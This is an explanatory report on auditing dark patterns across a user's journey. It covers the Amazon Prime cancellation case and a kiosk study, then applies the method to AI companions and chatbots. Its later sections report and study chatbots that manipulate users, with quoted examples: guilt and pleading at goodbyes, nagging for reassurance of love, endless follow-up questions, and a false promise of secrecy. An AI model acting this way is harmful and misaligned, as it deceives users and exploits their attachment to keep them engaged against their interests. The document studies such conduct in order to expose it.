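# Auditing Dark Patterns over Time in AI Chatbot and Companion Conversations

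## Dark patterns and AI conversations: the basic ideas

A dark pattern is a design that changes people's choices, or the information they base them on, in ways that serve the provider at the user's expense. Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term in 2010 for tricks on websites and in apps, such as subscriptions that start with one click but require a phone call to cancel, or fees that appear on the last page of the checkout. Researchers have mostly collected dark patterns as screenshots of single screens. In *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"*, Gray, Mildner and Gairola (2025) proposed Temporal Analysis of Dark Patterns (TADP), a method that follows the patterns across a user's whole experience of a service, from first seeing it to leaving.

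Many people now have long conversations with AI chatbots, some for help with work and some for company. The worry, as with websites before, is that a company may profit when someone talks for longer than they meant to or makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. But software generates each message in a conversation anew, so a method that finds manipulation in a sequence of screens may not find it in a sequence of messages. Whether it can depends first on what counts as a dark pattern, which researchers have not fully settled.

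### What counts as a dark pattern

Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, collected 19 definitions from academic papers, legislation and official reports, and found that they differ. Eight refer to the designer's intent. Whether a definition includes intent matters most when someone has to prove a case. Ten mention neither benefit to the service nor harm to the user. Some papers also list patterns that do not fit their own definitions. Brignull defined dark patterns as tricks, yet his list includes confirmshaming, where a site words the "no" option so that choosing it feels shameful. This is not a trick, because the user can see exactly what the site is doing.

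Mathur and colleagues concluded that the definitions do share two themes, which work well as tests. The first is whether the design changes the user's set of choices. It might make one option more laborious than another, remove an option, treat one group of users worse than another, or steer people while hiding how it steers them. A cookie banner with "OK" on the first screen and "refuse" several screens deep meets this test. The second is whether the design manipulates the flow of information, either by creating false beliefs or by holding back facts until they no longer help. Countdown timers in online shops can create false beliefs about how long an offer will last. In an earlier study that Mathur and colleagues cite, over 40% of the timers either reset when they ran out or made no difference to the offer.

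Every design shapes choices, so passing one of these tests cannot be enough to make a design dark. An employer who enrols staff in a retirement plan by default also changes their set of choices, and economists treat that as a standard example of a helpful "nudge". A dark design must also meet the other half of the definition, that the provider gains and the user loses. The loss is usually money or privacy on a shopping site, but in a conversation it is more likely to be time or some independence of judgement, both of which are much harder to quantify.

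### A vocabulary with three levels

Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, took on the problem of names. Academics and regulators had drawn up so many separate lists that the same trick often went by several names. The team gathered 262 entries from existing lists, merged the duplicates, and arranged what remained into an ontology, meaning a shared set of terms with fixed relations between them. It has three levels:

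- A high-level pattern is a general strategy, which could appear in any kind of service.
- A meso-level pattern is an angle of attack within that strategy. Its definition names something the user expects and what the design delivers instead.
- A low-level pattern is a specific means of execution, concrete enough that a person or a program could probably detect it.

Auto-play on a video site shows how the levels fit together. The low-level pattern is the next video starting by itself. It belongs to the meso-level pattern "attention capture", in which people expect to control how long they spend on a service but the design gets them to stay longer than they otherwise would. Attention capture belongs to "forced action", one of the five high-level strategies.

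| High-level strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that would make the user object | A shop adds an item to the basket without asking |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | A service lets people open an account in a minute and gives them no way to delete it |
| Interface interference | Gives some options an advantage through presentation | "Accept" is a large coloured button and "decline" is small grey text |
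| Forced action | Makes the user do something extra, or puts up repeated demands, before they can carry on | An app interrupts again and again to ask for permission to send notifications |
| Social engineering | Exploits cognitive biases and the wish to follow social norms | A travel site falsely claims that a room is about to sell out |

Gray, Santos and colleagues meant the upper two levels of their ontology, strategies and angles of attack, to apply in any medium, including voice interfaces and virtual reality. The low-level patterns are mostly about baskets, buttons and timers. Someone auditing a chatbot can therefore use the strategies and many of the angles of attack largely unchanged, but has to work out what they look like in prose. The ontology also covers designs that impair a user's choices regardless of the designer's intent, which makes it useful for chatbots, since no designer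 wrote their individual sentences.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next word (or fragment of a word) is. The software picks one according to those odds, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. If the words of the reply are w₁, w₂ and so on, then

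P(reply | state) = P(w₁ | state) × P(w₂ | state, w₁) × P(w₃ | state, w₁, w₂) × …

The conversational state, or "state" for short, is everything earlier in the exchange, including stored memory, that affects the next reply. The software usually picks each reply at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same message can get a different answer on a second try. One reply is therefore weak evidence about the system. An auditor wants to know the response policy, which is the probability of each kind of reply given the state.

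Suppose a user types "I should go to sleep." The model receives more than those five words. Its input usually begins with a system prompt, standing instructions that the company wrote and the user normally does not see. The prompt may include a persona with a name, a temperament, a backstory and perhaps a relationship to the user. The software may then add stored memory, meaning notes or extracts from earlier sessions. The current conversation follows, or as much of it as fits in the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or summarise the older parts. Memory can change a service's tone as well as its accuracy. When OpenAI announced an enhanced memory for ChatGPT, The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025) noted that recalling earlier chats could make its replies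 more familiar, or even intimate.

Training determines how likely a model is to produce a given reply. A developer first trains the model to predict enormous quantities of text. People then rate or compare its replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. This is a large part of why chatbots are polite and useful. It can also make them flattering, even if no employee asks for flattery, because people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

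Suppose a user tells a chatbot "I should go to sleep" and it replies, "Already? I was just about to tell you something." The reply could come from a line in the system prompt, a clingy persona, a note in memory that this user dislikes goodbyes, or a tendency from training. The user may even have asked for it. An auditor can't tell which from the transcript alone. The cause is easier to identify on a web page, because somebody designed the cancel button and put it where it is.

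### Companions and general assistants

A companion is a chatbot that a company offers, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant. Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) describes purpose-built companions as digital personas designed to build rapport over time, often with a human-like avatar, a customisable personality and long-term memory. A general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini mainly answers questions and completes tasks.

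General assistants and companion apps earn money in overlapping ways. General assistants rely on subscriptions, fees from businesses that build on the models, and sometimes advertising. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of chat adds to the company's computing costs without bringing in revenue that day, though heavy users are presumably more likely to renew. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI typically let people chat for free and sell subscriptions or extra features. They are selling the relationship, so their revenue depends much more directly on users' attachment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products that developers had optimised for engagement, including some companion apps, could foster psychological dependence.

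Audits should cover more than the apps that call themselves companions. In *AI Companions*, a report from a Stanford workshop, Linthicum (2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category", and survey data support this. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), based on a May poll by Elon University, reported that 27% of American adults who use the internet were "AI companion users". Detailed tables published under the same title (Rainie and Husser, 2026) show that 83% of those users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI.

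The 27% figure needs careful interpretation because the definition is very broad. People who used a language model at least occasionally qualified if they had used it in the past six months for any one of seven purposes, including entertainment, which two thirds of the group reported. Only 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly one in twenty and one in forty of all adult internet users, respectively. Question wording also matters a lot. When asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31% of the group said yes, but only 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when Rainie and Husser offered "just a tool" and "mostly a tool" as alternatives.

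The share is higher among young people, at least by their own account. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

### Engagement, persuasion and manipulation

People who worry about these products often run three ideas together, and an audit that does the same will accuse the wrong conversations.

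Engagement is the amount of use, measured in minutes, turns (single messages by either side) or how often someone comes back. It measures behaviour, not the reasons for it. A student who spends three hours working through a proof with a chatbot is highly engaged, and so is someone who tried to leave four times in three hours and gave in each time to a plea to stay. Many long conversations are long because people like them. In the Elon survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 27% of companion users said that their bot at times wants to keep them talking, but 77% also said that they often or sometimes feel better after using AI.

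Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or does. Its harmless form is rational persuasion, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes as open about its goals and respectful of the other person's autonomy. It succeeds only if the evidence holds up when that person examines it. For example, a chatbot that talks a user out of a bad loan by going through the interest payments has influenced them strongly but acceptably.

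Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often covertly. Writers differ on whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion or something closely related, but the answer matters little here. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) stresses the gap between a stated aim and a hidden one, which is a more useful idea for auditors. A chatbot may present itself as there to help while its developer has tuned it to sell an upgrade or retain the customer, an aim the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

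Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, and Mathur and colleagues describe both positions. Susser and co-authors hold that the person must not see how the influence works, while Wood and Noggle hold that manipulation can be completely open. Suppose a companion answers a goodbye with "Please don't go, I'll be so lonely." The appeal is in plain view, so on Susser's account it may not be manipulation unless the user fails to notice how it is working on them. Most people would still call it manipulative, and the vocabulary of dark patterns can describe it without settling the dispute, because the ontology already includes overt pressure, for instance under forced action, and has a meso-level pattern for appeals to emotion.

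The most direct evidence tying longer use to pressure also comes from farewells. According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people in the conversation longer than they intended because of psychological pressure, not enjoyment. Total minutes cannot show why people stayed, so establishing this required examining what the chatbot's message did as the user tried to leave.

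The same reasoning applies to short conversations and failed attempts. A chatbot that invents a discount deadline has manipulated the flow of information even if the conversation lasts two minutes and the user buys nothing. Auditors can use time spent and changes of mind to choose which conversations to read first, but they have to base their findings on the messages and how those messages affected the user's choices or information.

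## How a temporal audit of screens works

A screenshot can show that the "decline" link is small and grey, but not that the same person has already declined three times. In TADP, the auditor therefore reconstructs the user's whole experience of the service, which designers call the user journey, and labels the dark patterns along the way. Gray and colleagues developed the method using a single case, the process for cancelling an Amazon Prime membership.

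### Three levels and three steps

The auditor examines a service at three levels and makes a different kind of drawing for each. Designers already use all three kinds in ordinary product work.

- Within a page, the auditor looks for patterns that a user meets without navigating away, including any that appear only on scrolling. The drawing is an annotated wireframe, a simplified sketch of the screen with notes naming the patterns in it.
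- Between pages, the auditor traces how patterns repeat or build on each other during a task. The drawing is a task flow, which sets out the screens in order, with arrows for the possible moves and bars underneath to show how long each pattern lasts.
- Across the whole service, the auditor looks at how the company has put its products and processes together, including parts that users never see. The drawing is a service blueprint. Its top row shows what the customer does, and the rows below show the features the customer uses and the internal systems behind them.

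The audit has three steps. The auditor first identifies the patterns, using a standard set of definitions such as the ontology, and records their order and combination. The auditor also notes whether the user meets each pattern at a glance (a large coloured button), by interacting with one page (a price that appears only on scrolling), or cumulatively over several pages (a task that takes far longer than it should).

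Next, the auditor identifies what produces each pattern. This is often a button or a sentence, but it can also be the move between pages or the absence of something the user needs, such as a link to cancel. This makes the audit checkable, because another person can look at the same button and disagree.

Finally, the auditor describes how the patterns interact. Two patterns co-occur when both appear at the same moment or in the same stretch of the journey. They amplify each other when their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. In practice, auditors go back and forth between the steps, since they may need to re-examine a page that had looked harmless after learning something about the whole service.

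### The Iliad Flow, page by page

Most of the public evidence about cancelling Prime comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, which sued Amazon in June 2023. Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), the Iliad Flow ran in the United States from 2016 until about April 2023. The complaint gives only the FTC's side, but screenshots support much of its description of the pages.

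A customer first had to find the cancellation flow. One route on a computer was to open the account menu, pick the eleventh link in its third column, open a "Manage Membership" menu on the next page, and click "End Membership". That button led to three more pages instead of ending the membership.

Page 1 invited customers to look back at their "journey with Prime". It summarised the services they had used and offered links to start shopping, watching or listening, all of which took them out of the cancellation flow. The three buttons at the bottom were "Remind Me Later", "Continue to Cancel" and "Keep My Benefits". Only "Continue to Cancel" moved customers further through the flow, and clicking it did not yet cancel Prime.

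Page 2 offered cheaper ways to stay. Customers could switch between monthly and annual payments, or claim a discount if they were students or received government assistance. A message with a warning icon told them about the offers they would lose by cancelling. The same three choices followed, but "Keep My Benefits" was now "Keep My Membership".

Page 3 let customers ask for a reminder, keep the membership, pause it, end it on the next billing date or, at the bottom, choose "End Now". The FTC stressed that only "End Now" cancelled immediately, with a refund for the unused part of the billing period. This is true but slightly unfair to Amazon, since ending on the billing date also stopped future charges.

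A customer who made no mistakes needed six clicks to cancel Prime from Amazon's home page, but only one or two to join. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight taps over eight pages. By the end, the customer had seen the reminder option four times, including once in the menu before page 1, and the option to keep Prime three times.

The table lists the labels that Gray and colleagues gave these three pages. The last column adds whether someone who saw only one of the pages would have had enough information to assign the label.

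| Pattern | Where it occurs | What it looks like | Is one page enough to see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated choice architecture | All three pages | Options to stay or be reminded stand out more than the option to cancel | Yes |
| Personalisation | All three pages | Totals of the customer's own deliveries, films and songs | Yes |
| Urgency, scarcity and popularity claims | Pages 1 and 2 | A notice that 16 days of benefits remain | Yes |
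| Emotional or sensory manipulation | Pages 2 and 3 | Offers directed at people with little money | Yes |
| Nagging | All three pages | The reminder button keeps coming back | Only partly, because nagging is repetition |
| Adding steps and creating barriers | The whole flow | Three pages stand between "End Membership" and the end of the membership | No |
| Roach motel (easy to enter, hard to leave) | The whole flow | One or two clicks to join, six to cancel | No, and the sign-up process is needed too |

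The service blueprint also covers how people became members. Gray and colleagues found interface interference and sneaking in Amazon's promotion of Prime over cheaper stand-alone subscriptions, and obstruction when members looked for a way to cancel. According to the FTC, customers could buy Prime Video separately for less, but anyone who pressed the main button on its page signed up for all of Prime unless they noticed a grey "change" box beside the plan. People could also join through a television device such as the Fire TV, but could not cancel on it. An auditor who began at the "End Membership" button would miss both the Prime Video default and the inability to cancel on the device used to join.

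### Which patterns need the sequence

All three pages of the Iliad Flow contain patterns that an auditor could have labelled from a screenshot, so an audit of single screens would have found many problems. The flow is therefore a poor example of TADP finding harm in a series of steps that each look acceptable.

Two claims about journeys need different evidence. The first is that a journey contains single-step patterns, which are dark patterns visible in one step, and that following the journey shows how often they recur and which ones coincide. The second is that a journey can contain sequence-only patterns, which come from the number, order or arrangement of the steps and would remain even if every step were acceptable on its own. Gray and colleagues provide a lot of evidence for recurring single-step patterns. Their evidence for sequence-only patterns is narrower and consists mainly of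 the labels for obstruction.

Suppose Amazon had redesigned its cancellation pages. On page 1, it asks in neutral words whether the customer really wants to cancel, which protects people who clicked by accident. On page 2, it mentions a cheaper plan, which some customers are glad to hear about, with equally large buttons to accept or refuse it. On page 3, it asks whether the membership should end today or on the billing date. Each page is easy to defend, but a customer who has already decided to cancel still has to confirm it repeatedly. "Adding steps" might still apply, but nobody could establish that from a single page.

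To tell whether a design is "adding steps", the auditor needs some idea of how many the task requires. The sign-up process is an obvious but imperfect benchmark, because a confirmation page makes more sense before someone loses a service than before they try it for free. Click counts alone can't show whether a flow is acceptable either. After Amazon revised its cancellation flow in 2023, cancelling on a computer still took five clicks by the FTC's count, only one fewer than before. The FTC objected to the new version because it was still hard to find and still made customers go through material meant only to discourage them.

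Some patterns fall between the two types. A single "Remind Me Later" button is a convenience, and it becomes nagging only when it reappears after the customer has moved past it. Gray and colleagues nonetheless wrote "nagging" on wireframes of individual pages, explaining that the button was a recurring feature. They were using what they knew of neighbouring pages to label each one. This is reasonable, but it means that a pattern labelled on a wireframe may not be visible there.

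The "End Membership" button is another mixed case. Its wording is clear, and it misleads only because of what happens after the click. An internal Amazon working group reported in 2020 that customers were leaving the flow early because they wrongly believed they had finished cancelling. This is probably the best evidence in the case that the arrangement of the pages itself harmed customers, since nothing on page 1 had persuaded these customers to stay.

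### What the court decided and what it left open

The FTC sued Amazon under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on internet subscriptions, and its general powers against unfair practices. In September 2025, days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled on part of the case. Courthouse News' *Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC trial* (2025) describes two issues useful for thinking about sequences.

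Without holding a trial, Chun ruled that Amazon's sign-up process broke the law. The law requires a company to disclose the important terms before it collects billing information, and Amazon disclosed them afterwards. This is a clear example of a sequence-only problem, because a page that asks for a card number and a page that states the terms are each acceptable, and the violation lay only in their order. It was easy to prove because the law specifies the order.

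Chun left the question of cancellation to the jury. The law requires cancellation to be "simple", and there was conflicting evidence about what that means and whether the Iliad Flow met the requirement. Customers had to reaffirm their decision on three separate pages. Amazon pointed out that they could contact customer service instead, but the FTC alleged that Amazon told its customer-service staff to encourage callers to use the Iliad Flow. The parties disagreed about what standard to apply to the flow, not about how many pages it had.

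Amazon settled for $2.5 billion two days after opening arguments, so the jury never reached a verdict. The FTC said the settlement comprised a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and estimated that unwanted enrolment or deferred cancellation had affected 35 million consumers. Amazon also agreed to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and a way to cancel through the same method they had used to sign up, which must not be difficult, costly or time-consuming. These terms last for ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) noted that neither Amazon nor the two executives who settled with it admitted guilt. The settlement is strong evidence that designs like the Iliad Flow can be expensive, but it isn't a legal finding that the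 Iliad Flow was unlawful.

Gray and colleagues also cited a new FTC rule, "click to cancel", which would have written the benchmark into federal law by requiring that cancelling a subscription be as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court threw the rule out on procedural grounds in July 2025, restoring a 1973 version that covers only "prenotification" plans, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. These plans are mostly product-of-the-month clubs.

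The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking in March 2026, publishing no draft text and asking the public whether a new rule was necessary (Regulatory Oversight, *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking*, 2026). New York City has its own rule, in force since 1 October 2026, which requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026). An auditor who calls a cancellation process too long because it takes longer than sign-up can cite this rule in New York, but has to justify the comparison where no such rule applies.

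### Expert judgement and amplification

Once the patterns are labelled, an auditor can fairly easily establish co-occurrence from the task flow. Amplification is causal, and Gray and colleagues did not measure it. One of them labelled the patterns from the FTC's documents, then all three reviewed the labels and looked for combinations of patterns that might strengthen each other. They mostly called the amplification "potential", but sometimes dropped the qualifier.

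For example, they argued that showing customers how many films they had watched amplified the effect of the prominent "keep" button. This is plausible for someone who watches many films. But seeing a total of two films for the year may make a customer more determined to leave, in which case the patterns work against each other. Testing this would take an experiment that compares the patterns separately and together.

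Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that internal documents leaked in 2022 showed a 14% drop in cancellations after Amazon introduced Iliad. The drop suggests that the flow as a whole worked for Amazon, but it doesn't show which page was responsible or whether the pages had more effect together than separately. Some of the people who stayed may also have been happy with the discount.

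The FTC had a more informative measure, the share of people who entered the cancellation flow, failed to cancel, and then used no Prime services for the next 30 days. The benefits probably didn't persuade these people to stay. The figure is redacted in the public version of the complaint.

The labels also depend on who applies them. The FTC classed the requirement to go through several screens as "forced action", while Gray and colleagues put the extra steps under "obstruction" and used "forced action" only for the nagging. Gray and colleagues' own labels also had some inconsistencies. They listed urgency claims only for page 1 when examining pages individually, but for pages 1 and 2 when examining the flow, and they put "roach motel" under obstruction in one passage and sneaking in another. These differences cast little doubt on the conclusion that cancelling was needlessly hard, but they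 would matter more to anyone counting patterns and comparing the totals between companies.

Labellers disagreed more in *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), which used a larger group. Its 26 annotators, who had training in privacy or human-computer interaction, looked for dark patterns in car screens, and 5 of them found none. The researchers also built a matrix of which patterns appeared together and concluded that manufacturers often layered them to amplify harm. Such a matrix can show that two patterns tend to occur in the same place, but it doesn't measure their effect on the driver.

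### A second audit, at a McDonald's kiosk

In *Deception by Design*, Purohit, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied TADP outside the browser, to a McDonald's self-ordering kiosk in Germany. They went through the ordering process several times in person, recorded it from the start screen to payment, and redrew 12 screens. They used the same three levels and the same ontology as Gray and colleagues, but also had to deal with the many routes a customer can take when ordering lunch. This was much less of a problem in the Iliad Flow, where a customer who wants to cancel Prime has one goal and one route through the final pages.

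Purohit and colleagues simulated a hurried kiosk customer with a queue behind them. At every decision, this customer chose the first option that stood out or whatever the kiosk had already selected. This rule reduced a large tree of possible orders to one path that another team could repeat. They also noted the effort each choice took, such as the number of taps needed to accept an offer and to refuse it.

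The hurried customer starts with the "highlights", where a bright yellow banner advertises a returning item. After they choose a burger, the kiosk displays the full meal more prominently than the burger alone and attaches the word "only" to the cheaper choice. Choosing the meal leads to screens for size, side dishes and extras, with a progress bar that doesn't show how many screens remain. The customer can't skip to payment. After the order summary, the kiosk shows a full-screen advertisement for four more items, another pop-up offer and a donation request, then returns to the home screen. The customer can open the basket and pay only from there.

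Most of the labels again apply to single steps, such as the scarcity banner, the word "only" and the preselected options. But the kiosk comes closer than Amazon did to being a case where acceptable steps add up to something worse. Restaurants have always asked whether people would like fries, and asking once is hardly objectionable. The objection is to the sequence, in which the offers keep coming, the bill keeps rising and the customer can't go straight to payment.

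Some of the labels look too strict. Purohit and colleagues treated the exclamation mark in a "No thanks!" button as emotional pressure, and counted the confirmation message after "cancel order" as obstruction. That message also keeps people from losing a whole order through one stray tap. If auditors label every small friction as a dark pattern, they will find dark patterns accumulating in almost any long process, so the evidence for accumulation depends on how sound the labels are.

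The simulated customer is designed to always take the most prominent option, so the audit relies on the assumption that prominence steers people and can't be used to test it. The audit shows where a person who behaved that way would end up. Purohit and colleagues did not claim that the results applied to other users or kiosks, and they recommended testing more personas and paths.

At the level of the whole service, the researchers also considered the physical setting. People order standing up in public, with noise around them and others waiting, which may give them less time to think and may make prominent buttons more effective. This is a sensible extension of TADP, since the same screen could have different effects in a restaurant and on a sofa. As with Amazon, though, the researchers inferred this effect and did not test it on customers. They cite industry reports that kiosks raise the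 average McDonald's order by 11–30%, but executives attributed the increase to longer browsing as well as digital prompts, and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Practical limits and evidence beyond the screen

Gray and colleagues acknowledged that TADP takes a lot of work. The auditor has to reconstruct the experience in detail, so the method is a poor fit for "sweeps", in which regulators check many services quickly. The auditor also needs to know how designers draw user journeys, how people interpret interface elements, and what the common dark patterns are. Screenshots alone may not be enough, because they don't show where a button leads or what changes when someone presses it. Gray and colleagues faced this problem with the Iliad Flow, because they had no recording of anyone using it and had to piece it together from the images and descriptions in the FTC's case.

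The auditor also has to choose where the journey starts and stops. Gray and colleagues describe cancellation as a five-page process and the FTC as a four-page one, presumably because they started from different screens. This makes little difference to the argument about Amazon, but it would change measures such as the number of patterns per page.

In a later essay, *The Dark Patterns Knowledge Stack*, Gray (2026) proposes a broader way of organising the evidence. It has several layers of analysis, from the interface and users' characteristics to users' intentions and the wider social and technical setting. Gray argues that aligning these layers shows how manipulative practices at different scales relate to each other, how they change over time and how business metrics keep them going. TADP's service blueprint can already include a company's internal processes, but the knowledge stack puts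 far more emphasis on why a design persists.

The Amazon case shows why business metrics are worth including. The FTC alleged that Amazon judged the Iliad Flow by the number of cancellations it prevented, and the Prime team largely by its subscription numbers. In September 2020 the team made the sign-up page clearer, with a proper "No thanks" button and the price outside the small print. Subscriptions fell, and executives restored the old version. An auditor could document every page of the service accurately without learning that Amazon had tried a clearer sign-up page and withdrawn it because too few people signed up.

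## From sign-up to goodbye: where the method transfers

Much of a companion app consists of ordinary screens, such as a sign-up form, a shop, a settings menu and a cancellation page. An auditor can draw these as a task flow, as Gray and colleagues did for the Iliad Flow. But a companion can also pressure the user in the chat itself. For example, the character may beg the user not to open the cancellation page, even if that page is clear.

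In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) looked for conversational versions of known dark patterns. They went through published lists and kept 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots. Their taxonomy describes what might turn up and doesn't measure how often it does. They found examples of many of the patterns in real products but had seen no case of others, such as making people pay to avoid losing a companion's memories.

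The table follows a companion user through six stages and pairs a typical screen pattern with its closest counterpart in conversation.

| Stage | On a screen | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Default settings that share more data than the user expects | A promise to keep the user's secrets |
| First chats | Points and levels for the "relationship" | Early declarations of attachment, and a question at the end of every reply |
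| Time away | Daily rewards that lapse if the user stays away | Messages about missing the user or worrying about them |
| Payment | A large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" | A character that suggests upgrading, or a quarrel that uses up the free messages |
| Ending a session | A prominent "keep chatting" button | Guilt, or a hint of something interesting, in reply to a goodbye |
| Cancellation | Missing or unclear instructions | A plea to stay, or a demand for reasons |

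### An audit of five companion apps

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, followed most of this journey in real products. From more than 130 apps, they kept those that simulate relationships and let users customise a character, then chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. The five differ a lot; Replika gives each user a single companion, while Linky resembles a dating app with slot machines.

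In November 2025, a researcher worked through a script in each app and recorded the screen. The script had three rounds:

1. The researcher opened the app for the first time, made an account and created one character.
2. Before paying anything, the researcher explored the whole app, sent a few messages, tried features such as memory and voice, and clicked through all the settings.
3. The researcher bought some of the app's own currency and then a subscription, tried the paid features, and followed the steps to cancel.

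The team also checked what happened after 4 and 25 hours away. They noted any notifications, then reopened the app and sent a message.

Everyone on the team annotated the first round, partly to learn the method. Two researchers then annotated each app's later rounds independently and met to compare their notes. The final dataset had 575 annotations.

| Type of annotation | Number | Disagreements |
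|---|---|---|
| Information flow (missing, late, unclear or false information) | 87 | 4 |
| Choice architecture (missing, restricted or lopsided choices) | 100 | 8 |
| Other dark patterns | 89 | 11 |
| Anthropomorphism (presenting the character as human-like) | 171 | 5 |
| Stereotypes and erotica | 55 | 3 |
| Bugs and poor performance | 65 | 0 |

The first two rows correspond to the two tests that Mathur and colleagues drew from existing definitions of dark patterns. Together with the "other" row they make 276 dark patterns, a little under half of all annotations. (The separate counts add up to 567, so eight annotations are unaccounted for.)

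The disagreement rate averaged about 6%, measured after the annotators had discussed and matched their notes. It therefore doesn't show how often two people would independently spot the same pattern. Full agreement was not the goal, since the second annotator was there mainly to catch what the first had missed. The disagreement rate was twice as high for "other" dark patterns, where annotators had no fixed question to answer. For example, they disagreed about whether it was a dark pattern for a character to express gratitude after the user bought something. Most disputes about choice architecture were over the point at which ordinary marketing becomes manipulative.

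Rauh and colleagues collected some of the data TADP needs, though they did not use the method. They asked annotators to note when each pattern first appeared in the recording, but published only totals, which don't show order or combination. Replika had the most dark patterns, 63, and Nomi the fewest, 50, but these could have been spread through the journey or concentrated around the payment screens. An app with more features also gives annotators more places to find dark patterns.

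The researchers acknowledged that short walk-throughs can't capture behaviour that emerges over longer use, including much of the effect of memory and any features that unlock at higher relationship levels. They also kept customisation to a minimum. Their audit is good evidence about a new user's first days, when people probably make many of their decisions about settings and payment, but weak evidence about what users encounter in their sixth month.

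### Sign-up and first chats

Sign-up is the easiest stage to audit because nearly all of it is visible on screen. All five apps had default settings that worked against the user, such as making profiles public, turning notifications on, or selecting a paid chat model when free ones were available. Linky suggested that the user disable their VPN, which protects privacy by hiding where a connection comes from. The audit should also cover marketing, such as the description of Replika shown to new users, "a companion that truly cares", which Joshi and colleagues recorded.

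In the chat, a promise of secrecy can have the same effect as a default that shares too much. When Joshi and colleagues told Meta AI that they had a secret and asked it to promise not to tell, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". They point out that Meta doesn't let users opt out of having their chats used to train its models. An auditor can tell that the promise is misleading from that one message, so labeling it is almost as easy as labeling a dark pattern on a page.

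Questions are harder to label. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a particular design style, both asked for the dimensions of the room. The researchers labelled this "privacy Zuckering", a pattern named after Mark Zuckerberg in which a service gets people to share more than they intended. That seems too strict, since it is hard to choose a sofa without knowing the size of the room. They also found a dark pattern in ChatGPT's offer to interpret a medical report, although ChatGPT had advised the user to leave out their name and ID number. The same question can be helpful or intrusive, depending on whether the chatbot needs the answer for the task. An auditor should note beside the label whether it did.

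Once people start chatting, much of the relevant material appears in generated text rather than in the interface. Of the 171 anthropomorphism annotations in the five-app audit, 67 concerned the interface and 84 the model's output, while the team couldn't separate the two in the other 20. Characters often claimed a close connection with the user very soon after the first exchange. Linky, Paradot and Replika turned the relationship into a game by tracking it with levels, and some actions unlocked more "intimacy". Auditors can easily document points and levels with screenshots, but they need more evidence to decide whether "I feel so close to you" on the first evening is a dark pattern.

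Chen and Hiniker's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) provides some of the longer view that the walk-throughs lack. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were about 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories when asked for particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. The relationships had lasted from about a month to two years, and six participants had theirs with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

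Chen and Hiniker used these accounts to define "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to serve the product's interests over the user's. The term also covers designs that don't use AI, including confirmshaming and cartoon characters in children's apps that urge the player to do something. But a language model can make such appeals about anything the user mentions. One participant told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It replied that it was wondering whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better.

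A single message like that could pass as part of the companion's character. Another participant's companion asked every morning whether she really loved it, and kept asking no matter how often she swore that she did. This is nagging, like Amazon's recurring "Remind Me Later" button. The conversational version is harder to spot because the auditor has to recognise the same demand in different words each time.

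The study provides stronger evidence that these patterns exist across a range of products than of how common they are. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, approached some people who had already posted about their relationships, and saw only the excerpts that participants chose. They also write that the systems "are designed" to keep users, but interviews and chat excerpts can't establish this, because a transcript doesn't show what caused a clingy message.

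### Conversations that don't finish

Participants in the interview study said that their companions ended each reply with a question. When one young man told his companion that he felt better, the conversation could have ended naturally, but the companion asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief". Chen and Hiniker call this endless coaxing. Joshi and colleagues compare similar endings in ChatGPT and Claude to auto-play and infinite scrolling, though they accept that a chat is less passive. With auto-play, the next video starts if the viewer does nothing, whereas a chat continues only if the user replies.

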